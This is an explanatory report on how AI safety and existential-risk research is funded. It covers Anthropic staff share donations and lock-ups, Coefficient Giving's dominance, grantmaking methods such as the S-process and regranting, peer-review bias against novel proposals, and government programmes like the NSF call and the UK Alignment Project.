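- About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a scheme under which the company adds shares of its own to those they donate. Newer employees get one share for each they give. Longer-serving employees get three, according to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises an estimate by the technology news site TechCrunch that staff have pledged about $23 billion and that the company might add $53 billion.
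- Anthropic is giving 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund inside the company. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* quotes the company as saying that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay money directly to groups of people. Its first commitment is $200 million to study what AI does to jobs.

Anthropic staff donated shares to charity in August 2026, and the company matched them with about 28 million shares, which its board valued at $2 billion, according to Protos's report on the company's prospectus. But donated shares can stay in a donor-advised fund for years, so a completed donation may not have funded any researchers yet.

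The rest will arrive slowly, because shareholders agreed to sell in stages. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its first quarterly results as a listed company. From then on, most must sell through a written plan that sets the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many will have to wait 60 days after making the plan before they can sell. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* adds that holders of less than 0.5% of the company can start selling more on 15 December, and that the founders cannot sell most of their stock for 365 days.

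Under the prospectus, holders can sell their shares on a long series of dates. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes a version in which up to 1.6 billion shares could become available in the first 76 days and up to another 1.7 billion after the annual results. These are upper limits on sales, and many of the holders have made no promise to give to charity. KSL reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. A nonprofit that hired staff in late 2026 in the hope of Anthropic donations could therefore wait months for the first one.

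By then the shares may be worth much less or much more. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* reports that they opened at $111.50 on 19 November and had fallen to $82.78 by 24 November. Over those days the Public Benefit Fund's stake of about 850 million shares fell in value from roughly $95 billion to $70 billion, a loss about 14 times what all the funders in the table expect to commit in 2026.

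Nobody knows how much of this will go to work on existential risk. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, from March 2026, found many links between Anthropic and effective altruism. Nearly 30 employees had registered for one of the movement's conferences in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from four rival AI developers combined. Spear's' *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy* cites a count of more than 60 current and former employees who have pledged 10% through Giving What We Can, an organisation close to the movement. But such donors also care about global health and animal welfare, and they could fulfil the pledge by donating only to those causes.

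The largest forecasts cover donations to all causes, not only AI safety. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, though Stan points out that this is a modelled projection that depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing. If even 1% went to AI safety, that would be $400 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. Spear's gives another projection, from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, of $37 billion to $100 billion a year. It also quotes a philanthropy consultant, Ben Morton Wright, who had not yet seen hard evidence of billions being committed. He spoke before Anthropic listed, but the lock-up means there would be little evidence even if the forecasts are right.

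### Does one funder decide what exists?

Coefficient Giving has more than half the money, so it shapes the field even when it rejects no one. It says part of its job is to help create organisations it thinks should exist, and it has set up a programme, Project Tailwind, to find founders for them. It also encourages existing grantees to propose larger plans. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

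Coefficient Giving funds some of the people who would report on it. It is the main funder of the outlet Transformer, which disclosed this in its article on Anthropic's donors. It also supports Epoch AI, whose data many others use to judge how fast AI is advancing. This doesn't show that either has changed its conclusions to please the funder, but fairly few institutions in the field are independent of Coefficient Giving.

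Berger has said that he does not expect Coefficient Giving to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" and that there is plenty of room for other approaches. One of Coefficient Giving's teams plans for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years, while others work by subject and allow for longer timelines. Resolution will regrant a small part of its money to outside researchers. These arrangements spread decisions among more people, but Coefficient Giving has hired or funded all of them.

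Coefficient Giving is also trying to attract other donors, and according to Forbes India, other billionaires committed more than $200 million in 2025. The two funds they helped start focus on lead poisoning and economic growth, so this money has not made AI safety less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. Applicants whom Coefficient Giving rejected in 2025 could compete for about $154 million from the other funders in the table. Resolution's base grant alone equals 70% of that amount.

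More money alone would not solve this problem, whether it came from the same funder or another. Favaloro, a grantmaker on technical AI safety when the organisation was still called Open Philanthropy, wrote that its giving had been held back by a lack of grantmaking staff, and partly by the difficulty of hiring people with the right technical knowledge. When he and his colleagues looked for opportunities they had missed, they were surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start. In 2026 the organisation still describes staff time as its main limit, and now thinks there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

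Hazell (2026), a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in the field. If his estimate still holds, the 2026 total is $30 million to $60 million per grantmaker. A new donor could end Coefficient Giving's dominance of the funding fairly quickly by giving a large sum, but would probably have to hire from this small group, or take its advice, to decide where to give it.

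### Can AI wealth pay for scrutiny of AI companies?

One worry about conflicts of interest is that a donor might discourage work that would hurt a company in which the donor owns shares. Another is that, even without such interference, a fall in AI shares could cut the budgets of the people who watch AI companies. Stan stresses the second worry, arguing that independent scrutiny of these companies increasingly depends on their stock market value.

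Personal ties make the first danger easier to imagine. Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. Protos reported that the couple and Daniela's brother Dario, the chief executive, were among those who sold Anthropic shares in April 2026. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience team, which handles its grants for model safety.

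In early 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna told Forbes India that they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and remove any appearance of a conflict of interest. Neither the couple nor their foundation owns shares in OpenAI. After the transfer, they cannot get richer if Anthropic does well, but their charitable budget could still grow. A grantmaker who cares about that budget would have a reason to dislike a policy that cut Anthropic's value, though a weaker one than personal profit.

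AI companies also pay for outside research more directly. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, an international fund, on the grounds that no single organisation can ensure very advanced AI is safe. Giving through a fund puts some distance between the company and the researchers, but the company still decides whether to give again.

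There is some evidence that donors with AI shares will pay for work that could make those shares less valuable. Tallinn's priorities for grants include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and mechanisms for switching AI systems off, any of which could reduce the value of an investment in Anthropic. His spending on this work is stronger evidence than a statement of good intentions would be.

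The link between funding and AI share prices can help. If AI advances faster than expected, the shares will probably rise, and donors who hold them will have more to spend when the danger is most urgent. But a serious accident could destroy a company's value and its critics' budgets at the same time, just when governments and the public most wanted independent experts. Shares could also fall because investors had paid too much for data centres, even as AI systems kept improving.

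Nonprofits can protect themselves by holding reserves, and donors can sell some shares early and keep the proceeds in cash. A fall in Anthropic's share price would shrink future grants but, unlike the collapse of FTX, would not give anyone a claim on past ones.

Redwood's work on the Hugging Face attack shows that a nonprofit supported by Coefficient Giving can investigate a leading AI company. But that company, OpenAI, had asked for the investigation, and Moskovitz and Tuna own no stake in it. An equally damaging, uninvited investigation of Anthropic would be a harder test, because the field's largest donors and many of its hoped-for future donors own shares in Anthropic.

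## How do private grantmakers decide, and who is turned down?

Private funders choose AI safety projects in four main ways. They seek out people to support, publish calls for proposals, combine the rankings of several evaluators, or give individuals budgets to distribute at their own discretion. Each method favours different applicants, so a project rejected under one can do well under another.

### Funders who go looking

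Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees itself. Hazell, who made grants there for two and a half years, calls this active grantmaking. A grantmaker first decides which dangers matter most and what useful work nobody is doing, and may then write a plan for a new organisation and pitch it to possible founders, or ask an existing grantee to do the work. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, grantmakers also search for leads at conferences and in new research, and ask people with interesting ideas what they would do with a million dollars.

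Hazell did this with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. He had noticed that fellowships had a good record in AI safety, and suggested that the institute run one to teach practical policy skills. Its staff had already considered the idea, and his advice and a grant from Coefficient Giving persuaded them to go ahead.

Once a grantmaker has a candidate, she asks about the plan and the budget, talks to people who have worked with the applicant, and may consult an outside expert on the research. AI safety grantmakers mostly rely on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants, whereas grantmakers in some other areas of charity also calculate the good done per dollar. She can change the proposal, for example by suggesting a larger budget or by holding back half the money until the project reaches a milestone. Then she writes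 up the case for a senior colleague. Hazell warns that a grant can look obvious to a specialist but not to the person who has to approve it, so a good project that is hard to explain may fail at this point.

Active grantmaking can be quick enough to change what people do next. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and had other job offers. Coefficient Giving funded them to start an organisation, and she thinks a slower funder would probably have lost them.

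The applicant with the debate proposal can do little to get a grantmaker to approach her like this. A grantmaker might notice her if she had published something striking or worked at a well-known company. An equally good researcher who knows nobody in the field would probably have to wait for an open call.

### Open calls

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* invited proposals on a list of technical topics that its staff had chosen with their advisers. The funder expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and had much more available if it received enough good applications. It encouraged applications from people who had barely thought about the topics. Applicants could ask for anything from credits to run a company's models to money to start a new research organisation.

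A call like this lets people apply who don't know the grantmaker, but a single request for proposals can bring in 500 projects, according to 80,000 Hours. Spending an hour on each would take one grantmaker about three months of full-time work, and an hour isn't enough to investigate a project properly.

Funders try to limit the work for applicants and themselves by asking for little at first. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call that closed in October 2026, offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. The first application was meant to take less than an hour. The foundation expected to reply within four weeks and decide within eight, and most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million. The money would cover about 100 grants at the bottom of that range or five at the top.

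The funder's choice of topics can exclude an applicant before anyone reads her proposal. The debate experiment would not fit a call about middle powers, however well she designed it. Funders can also stop taking proposals. Hazell reports that Coefficient Giving paused its request for proposals on AI governance, partly to free its staff for active grantmaking. That may have been a good use of their time, but governance researchers whom the staff did not already know lost one of their few ways to be considered for a grant.

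### How the S-process divides money

The S-process is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method for combining the opinions of several evaluators. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, helped to develop the software and now uses the method for its own platform, Lightcone Commons. Its chief executive, Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, describes a procedure that works roughly like this:

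1. Each funder states a budget for the round.
2. Each evaluator writes a funding order. It names the project that should get the first dollar, how much that project should get before another becomes an equally good use of money, and so on down the list.
3. Each funder writes a similar order of evaluators to trust, of projects to fund directly, or of both.
4. When several people want to pay for the same thing, software splits the cost between them in proportion to their budgets. If one wants to give a project $100,000 and another $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the keener one pays the other $50,000.
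5. Everyone sees the result. If a funder changes anything, the others can respond, and the round ends when all of them approve.

Under the rule in step 4, if several people want to cover a cost *c*, a person with budget *B* pays *c* × *B* ÷ (the sum of all their budgets).

Suppose a funder trusts two evaluators, Ana and Ben, equally and gives each of them $100,000 to allocate. An established laboratory wants $120,000 to extend its tests of language models. The debate applicant wants $80,000. A mathematician with no publications wants $60,000 to develop a theory of what makes something an agent. Ana and Ben score how much good each further dollar would do, from 0 to 10:

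| Use of the money | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, first $80,000 | 9 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Debate experiment, $80,000 | 7 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Laboratory, next $40,000 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mathematician, $60,000 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |

A committee that went by average scores would spend the whole $200,000 on the first three rows and give the mathematician nothing. Under the S-process, Ben funds the mathematician first, and he pays all $60,000 because Ana does not want to contribute. Both want the laboratory to have its first $80,000, so they pay $40,000 each, which uses up Ben's budget. Ana gives her remaining $60,000 to the debate experiment.

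The mathematician got funding even though Ana gave the application a zero. That is useful if the best projects tend to look strange to most people at first, as work on AI risk did in 2010. But Ben's enthusiasm left the debate applicant $20,000 short, and the laboratory lost $40,000 that both evaluators thought it would use fairly well.

The method is riskier if a project could do harm, because a committee would at least have to listen to a member who saw the danger. Habryka gives participants no way to block each other's grants because he wants people with very different views to use the same platform. Participants can still argue, and Lightcone can refuse to send a payment through its own legal entities, but the funder could then pay the grantee directly.

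Participants could also try to make others pay. Ben might pretend not to care about the laboratory, so that Ana had to cover its whole $80,000 and he kept $40,000 for another project he favoured. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has taken part in four of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds, concedes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that people can game the system somewhat, but thinks it would be obvious if they did. By default, evaluators and funders on Lightcone Commons can read each other's orders, so a funder who caught Ben doing this could stop using his recommendations.

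Zvi (2025) raises a different objection in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, arguing that donors who consider only what one more dollar would do reward organisations for putting their best work at risk. An organisation that pays for its most important project out of reserves and applies for money for a less important one will score worse than a rival that leaves its best project unfunded and applies for money for that. The S-process has no automatic protection against this, so evaluators have to notice it themselves.

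### The first round of Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons took applications for its first round until 23 August 2026 and planned to announce recommendations around 23 October. It has since announced that the grants are decided. Habryka had expected participants to give $15 million to $25 million, and the tentative promises he listed came to about $24 million. Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million if other funders matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz offered about $5 million. The other promises came from two anonymous donors, two existing funds that each offered about $2 million, and two smaller donors.

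Tallinn and Moskovitz thus accounted for about 60% of the promised money. Both men already fund large parts of the field, but here they were letting different people influence where their money went. The confirmed evaluators included Zvi, Habryka himself, Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, which GiveWell had twice declined to recommend.

Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders send through them, and Lightcone takes another 3%. If funders sent $20 million, the evaluators would share $400,000. Habryka tells new evaluators to expect at least 40 to 50 hours of preparation and another 20 to 30 hours each round. He had named seven for the first round. If each spent 70 hours, and no two read the same application, they could spend just under half an hour on each of 1,000 applications.

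The application is short. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* asks what the applicant is working on, what she would do with the money, who is involved, and some logistical details. She does not need to belong to a nonprofit, and she can edit her answers after submitting them. Funders, evaluators and some other grantmakers on the platform can read the application by default, and they may tell outsiders that she applied.

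Applicants in India and Russia were unlikely to get a grant, however good their work, because Habryka had found it almost impossible to send money there. A commenter from India said that his country treats payment for research services differently from charitable donations, and asked whether Lightcone could hire him under a contract. Habryka agreed that this might be much easier and said he would look into it.

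He also differs from the Survival and Flourishing Fund on which applications deserve a full review. The fund normally expects applicants to first win a speculation grant, a quick grant from someone with a budget for the purpose. Its evaluators can make exceptions, but applicants without a speculation grant start at a disadvantage. Lightcone dropped this filter but also lets evaluators skip applications outside their expertise, so an unusual proposal may get in easily and then go unread.

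### Regranting

Manifund, founded by Austin Chen in 2023, also lets applicants get funding without going through a central office, because its regrantors do not have to persuade a committee. It publishes proposals and grants on its website, and applicants may receive the money within days. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025, including some that did not come from regrantors.

Publishing proposals can also attract other funders. The research firm Arb had raised about $10,000 for an overview of AI safety in 2024 when a post by Chen drew Open Philanthropy's attention to the project. Open Philanthropy planned to add $5,000. The project was already eligible for one of Open Philanthropy's open calls, and a staff member worried that applicants did not know how broad the call was.

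Lightcone Commons has tried to combine regranting with its slower rounds. A funder can give a regrantor a budget for immediate grants. If she gives a project $10,000 and the evaluators later allocate money to it, the first $10,000 goes back into her budget, and she can grant it again. This rewards regrantors for predicting what the evaluators will fund. Whether it also rewards them for finding good research depends on how well the evaluators judge research.

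Regranting depends more on personal contacts than any open call does. A regrantor who once supervised the debate applicant could judge her better and much faster than a stranger could. If she has never met a regrantor, she has to hope that one reads her page.

### How often applicants fail, and why

Few funders publish both how many applications they receive and how many they accept. The blogger Scott Alexander publishes both for his small-grants programme, which supports many kinds of projects besides AI safety. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 awards, a success rate of about 6%. About one in eight applicants succeeded in the Future of Life Institute's competition ten years earlier.

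Alexander also gave reasons to the 612 applicants he rejected. He told them that many of their ideas were great, but that he and his helpers could not evaluate some deeply enough to feel comfortable, had conflicts of interest with others, and sometimes did not have enough money. Other good ideas did not suit his approach to grantmaking. He thought a few applicants were suffering from delusions brought on by talking to chatbots.

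Lightspeed Grants, an earlier programme run by Lightcone, was even shorter of money. In 2023 it received about 600 applications requesting a total of roughly $150 million. It had originally planned to give away $5 million, about 3% of that, so even perfect evaluators would have had to reject most of the applications they liked.

A low success rate can also mean that most applications were weak. *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* describes one grantmaker's small programme on corrigibility, which means that people can correct an AI system or shut it down. More than 100 people applied, for sums from $1,000 to $300,000, and about 75% of the applications seemed unpromising at first reading. The grantmaker sorts applications into obvious rejections, obviously promising ones, mediocre ones, and ones that might be either very promising or an attempt to trick him. He spends much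 time only on the last kind. He usually refuses the mediocre ones because he expects most of the benefit to come from a few exceptional successes.

Zvi evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024 and 2025. He says he worked well beyond the required hours but still could not seriously investigate every application that might have been exciting, so he had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. In 2025 he gave low priority to training programmes and to organisations that support other organisations, partly because he expected the other evaluators to favour them. He gave high priority to groups that influence the policies of AI companies and governments, and to unfashionable theoretical research. A training programme could therefore have lost his support through no fault of its own, and would have needed more support from another evaluator.

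Zvi warns that donors looking for projects to support face adverse selection. Projects that are easy to recognise as excellent probably have funding already, and other funders have rejected many of the rest. A project is a better bet if the donor knows why other funders missed it, for example because she has worked with the people involved. He urges donors to use their local knowledge to fund projects that are hard for outsiders to assess. This is good advice for donors who have such knowledge, but others could use it to justify funding their friends.

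Grantmakers' backgrounds can have a similar effect on a larger scale. A critic of the major funders counted about four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate on their AI safety teams. He thought these teams might understand the merits of research better than those of advocacy, and complained that they did not use written scoring rubrics, which could have exposed the bias. A rubric would make decisions easier to compare, but the field has no agreed test of success, so someone would still have to decide what to score.

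### Why known organisations get the largest grants

The amount of money each employee has to give away varies enormously. These figures combine public records with estimates, and count only staff who work on AI safety grants:

| Funder | Grants in 2025 | Average grant in 2025 | Staff | Expected 2026 giving per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | none | none | 2 | $125M |
| Longview Philanthropy | unknown | unknown | 13 | $27M |
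| Coefficient Giving | 226 | $1.8M | 70 | $14M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | unknown | unknown | 8 | $12.5M |
| Schmidt Sciences | 27 | $370,000 | 2 | $10M |
| Lightcone Commons | none | none | 2 | $10M |
| Manifund | 234 | $26,000 | 1 | $6M |
| BlueDot Impact | none | none | 1 | $4M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 89 | $390,000 | 8 | $3.8M |

The last column is only a rough guide to how busy grantmakers are. Lightcone Commons and Manifund leave much of the judging to people outside their staff, and some of Coefficient Giving's 70 employees don't investigate grants. Hazell's worldwide estimate of 30 to 60 grantmakers is rough too. He spent only 20 minutes on it, and including programme leaders and advisers raised it to between 70 and 90.

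Even so, small grants are hard to justify because staff have limited time to investigate them. A Coefficient Giving employee with $14 million to spend could make eight grants of average size. If she made grants as small as Manifund's, she would need about 550, or more than two every working day. If she needs a week to investigate each project and, like Hazell, spends a third of her time on other tasks, she can investigate about 30 a year. Even if she approved all of them, the grants would have to average nearly $500,000 for her to spend the full $14 million.

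Evaluating the debate applicant's $80,000 request would take as much of that time as evaluating a far larger one, and possibly more. A grantmaker can judge an established organisation by its previous grants and published work, and by calling former colleagues. The organisation can usually spend another $5 million by hiring people it selects itself, so the funder leaves some of the judging to the organisation. Stan reported $36 million for Redwood Research, slightly more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all 89 of its AI safety projects in 2025.

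Grantmakers may prefer large organisations partly because these organisations are better at research that needs expensive computers and experienced managers, but some of the preference comes from contacts. *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, an announcement from Lightcone, said that the programme had picked its five or so evaluators for their general reasoning ability and for having networks that included applicants and their references. Such evaluators will make fewer mistakes about applicants their contacts know, and will learn less about the others.

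### Has the shortage moved from money to judgement?

Many grantmakers now think the field lacks people to assess projects more than it lacks money to fund them. Hazell regularly saw his colleagues at Coefficient Giving reject proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund, or leave them waiting, because nobody had time to evaluate them. Luke Muehlhauser, who used to run MIRI and is now a managing director at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. If he hired one fewer grantmaker, he said, that money would usually sit in an account for another year.

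These sources know the work, but they were encouraging people to become grantmakers. 80,000 Hours also has a stake because Coefficient Giving is its main funder, though it says other major funders have told it the same thing. However, admitting that it turns away good proposals does not make a funder look good. Open Philanthropy also offered in its 2025 call to spend much more than $40 million if the applications were good enough, which fits the claim that lack of money was not what held it back.

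Coefficient Giving was already short of staff when it was called Open Philanthropy. *New roles on my team*, a recruitment post from that time, described its giving on technical AI safety as far below where it should be. It has since hired more people, but its budget has grown so fast that it is still short of staff.

Other funders have had the opposite experience. When Zvi first evaluated for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021, he struggled to find applications worth supporting. By 2024 he found plenty, and in 2025 even more, many from organisations that were outgrowing what the fund could afford. The fund planned to give about as much in 2026 as in 2025, while Coefficient Giving expected to more than double its commitments. Alexander listed a lack of money and a lack of time to evaluate applicants among his reasons for refusing people in 2025.

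Some evaluators have found projects they cannot pay for, while Coefficient Giving, a much larger funder, is no longer short of money, if it ever was, and cannot spend it quickly enough. Moskovitz's $5 million for Lightcone Commons is an obvious way to connect the two, but it equals only half a percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

A funder might have a good reason not to give much more. Zvi's standard for a worthy project may be lower than Coefficient Giving's, or just different. Favaloro and his colleagues looked for projects that had been missed and found few, which suggests that more grantmakers would not immediately have found many. To test whether the standards differ, Coefficient Giving's staff could assess the projects that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators liked but could not afford, without knowing where they came from. If most passed, there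 would be a clear case for moving money between funders. If most failed, the field would need better projects, or at least a debate about standards.

In policy work there may be too few organisations to fund. Leicht, in *The Flood*, describes AI safety advocacy in Washington as a handful of groups that mostly think alike about tactics. He expects that newly rich AI company employees will find few options, and will either keep their money or give these groups more than they can use well and provoke a political backlash. A new grantmaker would help only if it helped to create different groups.

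Money could also become scarce again. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked people who knew the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent said that Claude had estimated 10%, but that their own guess would have been higher. If that happened, funders that had just hired dozens of grantmakers would have much less money for them to distribute.

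### What funders are trying

Coefficient Giving's main attempt to get more projects worth funding is *Project Tailwind*, which calls for founders to take on problems in AI safety that nobody is responsible for. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, a team can get up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, or more if it has a strong record and an exceptional plan. This suits a funder with few staff, because one investigation can lead to a very large grant, and the new organisation can then hire researchers whom the funder would never have had time to assess. The debate applicant would benefit only if somebody else founded a group that wanted to hire her, or if she was willing to become a manager.

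Other funders are trying to make small grants easier to assess. In summer 2026 the website grantmaking.ai opened a $1 million round for work on reducing existential risk from AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* describes grants of $5,000 to $50,000 per project, enough for 20 to 200 grants. Anyone could contribute reviews, which other donors could also use. Individuals could apply without a legal entity and receive the money through Manifund if they published short updates every three months. BlueDot Impact also started making fast grants to new projects and individuals in 2026. The debate applicant would have a decent chance of getting enough money from these programmes for a small trial with a few judges, but not for the year's salary and computing that her full experiment requires.

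Funders are also looking for more people to evaluate applications. In *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, Kim (2026) mentions that she was developing a course on AI safety grantmaking for BlueDot. A course can teach someone how to read a budget or call a referee, but it will take longer to find out whether its graduates pick good projects. Meanwhile, funders compete for the few people whose judgement they already trust. Alexander agreed to help evaluate applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428*, and expected to hold his own programme's next round the following winter. Habryka also named him as someone he hoped to recruit for Lightcone Commons.

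In 2026, Zvi was an evaluator for both Lightcone Commons and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He wrote in *Giving Tuesday* (December 2026) that he had no time that winter to update the long list of charities he had published for other donors.

AI might save evaluators some of this time. Habryka gives his evaluators a generous allowance for using language models and lets each decide how to use it. Lightcone's staff rate every application from one to five stars when it arrives, and attach a score from Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote the text. But applicants can also use AI to produce a polished proposal in minutes, so good writing has become a weaker sign that someone has thought a project through. An applicant without publications or contacts may have only the written proposal to offer as evidence.

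## Do governments pay for research on existential risk?

Governments fund some research on existential risk from AI, but the sums are small and the work is usually labeled as something else, such as robustness or security. A public science agency should suit an applicant who knows no private donors, because it will have experts review proposals even from people it doesn't know. How much this helps her depends on how reviewers treat unusual ideas, and some good evidence on that comes from medicine.

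### Do reviewers mark down novel work?

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment in an American medical school's grant competition, which drew 150 short proposals for research on diseases of the hormone system. They recruited 142 senior and junior researchers, who each scored 15 proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, giving 2,130 scores. They assigned the proposals at random and kept authors and reviewers anonymous, so friendship and reputation could hardly affect the scores.

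The experimenters measured novelty by looking for unusual combinations of topics. A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical subject terms, and the experimenters checked every pair of terms to see whether the two had appeared together in a published paper. They then ranked the proposals by the share of pairs that had not. For example, a proposal with 12 terms has 66 pairs, so if 33 of them were new, its share would be half.

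Reviewers gave the more novel proposals lower scores. The most novel proposal scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, based on 689 scores for proposals from within the university, where the experimenters could control for the topic and the author's publication record. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth, and among fairly conventional proposals a little more novelty helped. Reviewers disagreed no more about very novel proposals than about ordinary ones, which is discouraging for methods such as the S-process that can save an unusual proposal from rejection only if at least one evaluator strongly favors it.

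Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own research, with the closest reviewers scoring about one point below the most distant. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because experts notice more flaws. Using only the closest reviewers' scores would have moved the average proposal about 32 places in a ranking of 150.

Random assignment makes the finding about closeness fairly secure. The novelty penalty is less so, because nobody can assign novelty at random, and very novel ideas may really be worse on average. The experimenters could not check this because they did not know which proposals would have worked.

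A funder can also discourage unusual work through the terms of its grants. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to support three projects. Its reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He took the money and put nearly all his effort into the third, knowing he would probably lose his funding if it failed. It worked within four years, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work it led to.

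Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tell this story and ask whether more lenient funding terms would lead scientists to take more such risks. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research charity, funds people instead of projects. It appoints them for five years, is lenient at the first review, and gives anyone it drops two more years of funding. A standard NIH grant pays for a specified project for three to five years, and the reviewers who decide on renewal tolerate little failure.

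The study compared Hughes investigators, appointed in 1993–95 according to Slate, with NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes. It weighted the second group to resemble the first and compared how their output changed. Joining the Hughes programme raised a scientist's output of papers by an estimated 39%, and output of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. Hughes investigators also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less often than any they had written before their appointment.

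Azoulay and colleagues interpret the flops as a sign that Hughes investigators took more risks. But the investigators' total output rose slightly more than their flops did, so the share of their papers that flopped hardly changed. That share should probably have fallen if the institute had merely picked better scientists, so the result is still some evidence of risk-taking. The investigators also gained money and prestige, so it is hard to attribute any added risk-taking to the patient terms alone.

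Some of this should apply to AI existential risk, because reviewers in any field judge unfamiliar ideas by what they already know. Short renewal cycles should be a bigger problem for this research. Capecchi had convincing data within four years, but a researcher studying systems that don't exist yet may not have any by then.

Other parts of the evidence apply less well. The medical reviewers presumably all thought hormone diseases were worth treating, whereas a computer scientist reviewing the debate proposal may doubt that there is an existential risk to reduce. The novelty measure would miss what makes the proposal unusual, since language models, medical questions and human judges are an ordinary combination of topics. Citations don't measure whether research has made extinction less likely. The Hughes institute appoints established scientists, so a funder that copied it would do little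 to help someone two years out of a doctorate. A funder who expects transformative AI within five years may also think that is too long to wait for results.

### The National Science Foundation's programme

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a call for research on making machine learning safe in settings such as hospitals and vehicles. The call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two years for about nine projects a year. Open Philanthropy gave the NSF $5 million for the programme.

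Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. Only universities and research nonprofits in the United States could apply, so the debate applicant would have needed an American institution to submit her proposal.

Parts of the call came close to alignment research. The NSF wanted to prevent systems from "competently achieving unintended objectives", and it invited methods for inspecting a model's internal logic. It excluded research that made a system safer only by making it more accurate, and research on defending systems against adversaries. Reviewers could have disagreed about whether an AI debater trained to mislead people counted as an adversary.

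The NSF required applicants to define safety precisely, give the conditions under which their system would be safe, and explain how they would test it. It returned proposals without review if they lacked any required section. These demands are sensible for software that brakes a car, but much harder to meet for a system more capable than any that exists, because nobody can list the conditions it will face.

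The NSF awarded $10.9 million in its first round, according to *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies*. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, reported 11 winning projects, an average of nearly $1 million each. Several were about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Another award, listed by the unofficial database GrantEngine, supports tests on miniature self-driving cars and runs until July 2027. A narrow count of existential risk research would probably exclude most of this work.

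The National Science Foundation now lists the programme as archived. This is weak evidence of a political decision, because the foundation had planned only two deadlines for it, and the second was in January 2024, a year before Donald Trump returned to office.

Federal science funding became less dependable after that. The Trump administration asked Congress to cut the NSF's 2026 budget by more than half. Congress kept most of the money, but university researchers who planned to hire doctoral students for several years still had to worry about the next budget request.

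The US government also moved away from the word "safety". In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A month later the White House published an AI Action Plan that called for research on interpretability, robustness and the control of AI systems, with the NSF among the agencies involved. These topics overlap heavily with alignment research, so the government had not turned against the technical work, but the plan set aside no specific sum for it.

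### Britain's Alignment Project

The clearest example of a public programme for alignment research is the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025). It opened on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The British fund was larger, though the Open Philanthropy figure leaves out security and field-building.

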